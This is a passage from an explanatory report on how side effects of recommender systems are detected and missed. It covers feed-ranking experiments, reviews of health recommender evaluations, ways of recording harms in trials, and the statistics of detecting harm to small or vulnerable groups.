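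Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic is the most promising of the five. It reduced polarization about as much as Add News did and did not significantly worsen people's experience, perhaps because it only reordered posts they would have received anyway. However, the confidence interval for experience extends to a fall of about 0.05 standard deviations. Neither remedy tested on Facebook in 2020 detectably reduced polarization, so what a feed promotes or demotes may matter more than turning off part of the ranking.

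Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform used such a ranker for all its users, because the ranker would also work on phones and would give politicians and journalists a reason to write more constructively. Side effects could grow for the same reasons. Under Uprank Bridging, for example, a campaign could get an attack on its opponents ranked higher by adding a sad personal story. Prosocial Ranking Challenge reports that some of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will let Bluesky users choose such feeds.

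## How side effects are detected and why they are missed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge asked participants about their experience and found that its feeds had made it slightly worse. Many evaluations would have missed this. Researchers will overlook a side effect if they don't measure the outcome, if the people it harms are absent from the study or too few to shift the average, or if it falls on people outside the experiment. Nearly half of the studies in one review of 73 health recommenders involved no users, so they could not have detected harm to anyone.

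### Eight ways to look

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends distinguishing between how a system behaves, how people use it and what happens to them. For example, a sleep app might recommend an earlier bedtime, its users might open it more often at night, and they might then sleep worse. No single method covers all three well.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Who can use it |
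|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running control group | Slow or cumulative changes | Harms that nobody records | The operator |
| Follow-up after an intervention | Whether an effect lasts or reverses | Harm to people who can't be reached | The operator, or researchers who can contact participants |
| Logs of items shown and chosen | Whether the feed changed or the user did | How people slept or felt | The operator and its research partners |
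| Repeated surveys | Changes in mood, sleep or regret | People who don't answer | Anyone who can reach users |
| Browser-extension experiment | Effects of a feed the operator hasn't tested | Phone use, and effects of changing everyone's feed | Outside researchers |
| Data donation | What particular people received over months | What another ranking would have done | Researchers with willing users |
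| Outside testing | Dangerous recommendations | How often real users get them | Anyone who can use the service |
| Incident reports | Rare or unexpected harms | How common the harm is | Users, doctors, journalists |

### Methods for operators

A company might keep a long-running control group by leaving a random 1% of users on the old system for a year while everyone else gets each new change. This can catch damage that builds up. For example, a company that rejects any change that lowers satisfaction by more than 0.5% could still launch 20 changes that each lower it by 0.2%, which together lower it by nearly 4%. The control group would reveal the total, though not which changes were responsible. The company also has to count people who quit, because otherwise a system that drives away its unhappiest users will seem to have made users happier.

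Follow-up after a programme ends matters because benefits can reverse and side effects can persist. Luo and colleagues found that late-night viewing was still higher eight weeks after the sleep campaign.

Logs need to record what the system showed as well as what people chose. If someone plays 20 gaming videos one week and 30 the next, their taste may have changed, or the system may have shown them more gaming videos. A log of plays alone can't distinguish these explanations. If the feed showed 100 gaming videos in the first week and 150 in the second, the person played 20% both times, and the increase came from the system.

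Surveys can cover outcomes that logs don't, especially if researchers question the same people before and after a change, but they still need a randomised comparison. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes Fang and colleagues' four-week study of chatbot use, in which people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The version of the chatbot, which the researchers assigned at random, made no significant difference. Participants chose how much to use it, so reverse causation could explain the link between heavier use and worse outcomes.

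### Methods for outsiders

A browser extension lets researchers test a new feed without the platform's cooperation. The platform can break the extension, even by accident, by changing the code of its web pages. The method also can't show what would happen if the platform retrained its own recommender.

In data donation, users download their records from a platform and give them to researchers. European data-protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, but a company's standard download may leave out the posts a user scrolled past. Donated records can show that someone's feed filled with dieting videos over six months, but researchers also need records of searches and of what the system offered to tell whether the system caused this or the user sought the videos out.

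Outside testers use a service as a vulnerable person might and record what it recommends, as Maxwell did with Tessa. This can expose dangerous advice, but it doesn't show whether anyone has been hurt.

Incident reports are most useful for harms that nobody thought to look for. Three complaints could mean three harmed users or 3,000, because most people don't complain. Researchers can still use a complaint to decide what to test or ask about next. NEDA received a complaint about Tessa's food advice seven months before it withdrew the chatbot.

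### What evaluations of health recommenders measure

*Health Recommender Systems* (De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 73 studies of systems that recommended things such as recipes, exercise or doctors to the public. In 34 of them, the researchers tested the algorithm without users. A common test of this kind hides some of the recipes people rated highly and checks whether the system can pick them out. It measures how well the system predicts taste, so it can't detect an injury or a rebound effect.

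The other 39 studies involved people, but their samples were usually small, averaging 59 participants when one study of 8,057 is excluded. Only 17 studies gave their duration, which averaged 68 days.

Six of the studies were randomised trials, and only three of these measured health or wellbeing:

- one measured wellbeing over four weeks
- one measured stress over about a month
- one measured blood sugar over more than three months but didn't report how many people took part

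The other three measured how people rated messages about giving up smoking, how often they opened an app, and how accurate a diet recommender was.

De Croon and colleagues did not code whether studies recorded adverse effects, so it isn't clear how many did. Only nine studies reported approval from an ethics board. Some measures were also poor proxies for health. One study defined a system's "performance" as how long patients' blood sugar stayed in a healthy range, but another defined it as the number of messages sent.

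Newer reviews have found similar gaps. *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice* (El Miayar and Berrado, 2026) covered 136 journal articles and found that 72.8% of the studies tested the system only on existing data, while 5.1% tested it in real-world use. Four studies focused on clinical outcomes, a category that included patient safety, and another 29 measured a mixture of outcomes. The newer review also includes systems for doctors, which De Croon and colleagues left out, so the comparison doesn't show that standards have fallen since 2021.

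Most of these systems were research prototypes, which can't harm anyone if nobody uses them. The lack of evidence is more worrying for commercial apps, whose operators may never publish an evaluation.

*Mapping Digital Nudges and Recommender Systems for Obesity Prevention* (Forberger, Reisch and colleagues, 2026) covers only evaluations with users. Of the 94 it found, seven were randomised trials. Only 25 reported how long they lasted, from a week to three years. Results were entirely positive in 68 and mixed, negative or neutral in the other 26, but a positive result could just mean that people liked the system.

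At least 37 of the 94 evaluations had 30 participants or fewer. A trial that splits 30 people into two equal groups can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so finding no harm in such a trial is very weak evidence of safety.

Short tests also miss gradual changes. Forberger and colleagues note that a recipe recommender may learn a user's tastes so well that it gradually recommends fewer healthy recipes. They found no research on how developers monitor this.

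Reviews of systems for patients report similar findings. *Health recommender systems to facilitate collaborative decision-making in chronic disease management* covers 45 articles and concludes that most systems aim to change behaviour but little research tests whether they succeed. In *Diet-Related Health Recommender Systems for Patients With Chronic Health Conditions*, 12 of the 15 studies reviewed included an evaluation. One of these 12 tested accuracy with a single older adult and an unstated number of dietitians.

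### Recording harms in a trial

Researchers who test behaviour-change programmes usually borrow their rules on harm from drug trials. Those rules define an adverse event as an "untoward medical occurrence", which includes a broken ankle but not shame at missing a target. Papaioannou and colleagues cite a review of trial protocols. In 10% of them, the researchers planned to record no harms because the intervention was behavioural and they didn't expect it to cause any. Only 15% listed the harms to expect.

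One recommended approach is to identify plausible harms before a trial begins, using a method called the dark logic model. The research team first works out how the intervention could backfire. It then searches for evidence on similar interventions, including studies that weren't trials. Finally, it asks patients, members of the public and the people who would deliver the intervention which harms matter to them.

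Recording every event would waste time on things like colds, so a research team should concentrate on the most plausible and serious harms. The team should list these harms in its protocol and explain any exclusions, so that it is harder to pick convenient results later.

During the trial, the main outcome measure can reveal a rebound effect. Direct questions cover the other expected harms, and an open question lets participants mention anything else. Asking about a specific harm may suggest it to participants, but if both groups get the same question, suggestion should raise reports in both. Both groups should also be asked at the same times, because a group with more appointments has more chances to report problems.

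These recommendations come from a literature review and discussions with trial experts. Papaioannou and colleagues did not test whether trials that follow them detect more harm.

### An imaginary walking recommender

Suppose an app gives inactive adults a daily step target and suggests routes. It raises the target by 10% after each week the user meets it. Researchers randomly assign 600 people to this app and 600 to one that only counts steps, and follow everyone for six months.

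The app could backfire by raising step targets too high. Someone who starts at 5,000 steps and meets the target every week for 12 weeks would have a target of about 15,700, and the rule sets no upper limit.

*Early Explorations of Recommender Systems for Physical Activity and Well-being* (Said, 2025) says that standard measures rarely capture injury, guilt or peer pressure. It also describes imagined cases of harm. In one, a runner called Maria feels exhausted but follows her smartwatch's advice to do a hard workout, and she strains a muscle. In another, Carl has a knee injury but can't tell his device that his goal has changed, so it keeps recommending hilly bike rides.

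The walking trial's list of plausible harms might look like this:

| Harm | How it could happen | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | The target rises faster than the body adapts | Ask about pain that interfered with normal activities |
| Rebound effect | A user misses the target, gives up and walks less than before | Measure steps at six months, including for people who deleted the app |
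| Risk compensation | A user walks more but stops swimming | Ask about other exercise |
| Shame | The app marks missed days in red | Use an open question and interviews |
| Compulsive exercise | A user with an eating disorder feels unable to rest | Use a screening questionnaire at the start and end |
| Danger on a route | The app suggests an unlit path | Ask about falls, traffic and harassment |

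The team would show this list to physiotherapists, people with arthritis and people who have recovered from eating disorders. These reviewers might add harms or point out that a question is hard to answer honestly. The team should also decide which events, such as a collapse or an assault, it needs to hear about immediately instead of at the six-month survey.

The questions have to make sense to both groups. For example, researchers could ask "In the past month, how often did you feel guilty about not exercising?" rather than "Did the recommendations make you feel guilty?", which people who got no recommendations can't answer. They could then ask how much this concerned them.

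Suppose 48 people (8%) with the recommender and 30 (5%) in the control group report pain that interfered with normal activities. The best estimate is that the recommender caused 18 extra cases, not 48, with a 95% confidence interval from about one extra case to 35. The researchers should report the numbers for both groups even if the difference isn't statistically significant, because other teams can combine them with their own results to study rarer harms.

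### When a benefit hides a loss

Suppose the walking app raises wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations for 95% of users and lowers it by 1.0 for the other 5%. The average effect is

(0.95 × 0.1) − (0.05 × 1.0) = +0.045 standard deviations

The average improves even though one user in 20 suffers a large loss. A bigger trial that compared only averages would make researchers more confident that the app helps. To detect the harm, they need to compare vulnerable people between the two groups. The table shows the approximate sample needed for an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

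| Comparison | Effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All users | +0.045 | 7,800 |
| Users known to be vulnerable | −1.0 | 340, of whom 17 are vulnerable |
| Users flagged by a questionnaire | −0.45 | 780, of whom 78 are flagged |

The last row assumes that the questionnaire flags every vulnerable user and an equal number of users who are not vulnerable. Even a questionnaire this crude reduces the required sample by about 90% compared with the first row. But if vulnerable people lost only 0.3 standard deviations, a trial would still need about 3,500 people in each group, even if it could identify them perfectly.

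Researchers who don't know who is vulnerable could count the people who get much worse, but wellbeing goes up and down without the app too. If wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and these ordinary changes have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about 7.7% of the control group will fall by at least 1 point during the trial. In the app group the figure would be only 8.0%, because the small benefit to most users prevents some large falls. A trial would need about 90,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably.

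Some proposed measures would make such losses invisible. *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems* (2025) suggests measuring health improvement as

(average for users − average for non-users) ÷ average for non-users

If users walk 6,600 steps a day on average and non-users walk 6,000, the formula gives an improvement of 10%. The result is the same whether every user walks 600 more steps or 95% walk 800 more and 5% walk 3,200 fewer. The formula also compares people who chose the app with people who didn't, and the first group may have walked more to begin with. The paper gives body mass index as another possible measure, but a lower average could include underweight people losing more weight.

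### False alarms

Looking at more groups and outcomes increases the risk of false alarms. If the walking trial measures ten outcomes in each of eight subgroups, it has 80 results. Even if the app does nothing, about four of them will be significant at the 5% level, and about two of those will be in the direction of harm.

A strict correction for 80 tests would require a p-value below 0.000625 (0.05 ÷ 80). The trial would then need about 2.3 times as many people to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by choosing a few likely harms in advance and treating other results as leads to investigate. A second trial is a good check, since a false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of appearing again in the same direction.

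Serious harms may need a quicker response. If three people collapse while using the recommender and nobody in the control group does, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the team should still find out what happened. Papaioannou and colleagues recommend trying to judge whether the intervention caused each event, though they admit this is often difficult.

On a large platform with ten million people in each test group, by contrast, even an average difference of 0.001 standard deviations would be statistically significant. A difference that small would hardly matter if everyone were affected equally, but it could matter a lot if it came from large losses for a few people.

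### People missing from the studies

Subgroup analysis can't detect harm to groups that are missing from the study. *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity* (Figueroa, Torkamaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have rarely tested these systems with poorer people or with racial and ethnic minorities. Most studies come from the US and China, and few from low-income countries. In one review the paper cites, users were recruited during development for only 10 of 51 systems.

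Advice that is harmless for the people in a study may be dangerous for others. An evening walk, for example, is reasonable in a quiet suburb but not where the streets are unsafe after dark. A meal planner tested on well-off users may recommend food that a poorer user can't afford. Figueroa and colleagues want systems to account for such barriers, for instance by offering indoor exercise or recipes that fit a budget. Their article argues from selected examples, so it doesn't establish how often current systems cause this kind of harm.

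Forberger and colleagues also found that only two of the 94 evaluations included children under 15, while 28 tested people aged 18 to 40 and 23 didn't report participants' ages. Most of the articles didn't say who the system was for, which makes it hard to judge whether it was tested on the right people.

Safety rules can also keep the people most at risk out of a trial. Hahn's trial of MyFitnessPal excluded women with a history of eating disorders. Such exclusions protect people, but an operator that relies on the result should either exclude the same group from its users or find a safer way to gather evidence about that group. Researchers should also try to contact people who drop out.

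### Effects on producers and other users

An experiment that randomises individuals gives a clear answer if each person's outcome depends only on which group they are in. This assumption often fails for recommenders. Stray and colleagues count content producers and non-users among the people a recommender affects, and list measuring recommenders' causal effects as an open problem.

Suppose a new ranking gives angry posts 30% more views, and a platform tests it on 1% of users. A political party whose posts normally get 100,000 views would gain about 300 per angry post, which its staff would hardly notice. After a full launch it would gain 30,000, and the staff would have a reason to write more angry posts. Even if they wrote more during the test, users in both groups would see them, so comparing the groups could miss the change. Tests before Facebook launched its new ranking in 2018 were therefore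 unlikely to reveal how parties would respond.

Users affect one another too. Suppose the walking app has a leaderboard, and its recommendations lead Ana to walk 1,000 extra steps a day. Her friend Ben, who is in the control group, walks 400 more to keep up. The trial then measures a benefit of only 600 steps. If Ben instead feels bad about falling behind, the app has harmed the control group, which makes Ana's group look better by comparison. The trial would also miss any harm to residents of a quiet street that the app fills with walkers.

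Many recommenders use one person's choices to decide what to show another. Forberger and colleagues found no study that reported how one user's actions changed the options other users saw.

Researchers can reduce these problems by randomising whole towns, schools or groups of friends. This requires a much larger trial, because people in the same group tend to be alike. If differences between towns account for 2% of the variation in step counts, a trial with 500 people per town needs about 11 times as many participants as one that randomises individuals.

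Another option is to switch the whole service between the old and new versions every few weeks. This works poorly when effects last, as they did after the sleep campaign, because the new version's effects carry over into the weeks when the old version is running. Switching every few weeks also gives producers little time to adapt.

A platform could instead randomise producers, ranking some producers' posts by the new formula for every reader. This would show whether those producers change what they write. But they would still be competing with producers ranked by the old formula, so they might respond differently than they would after a full launch.
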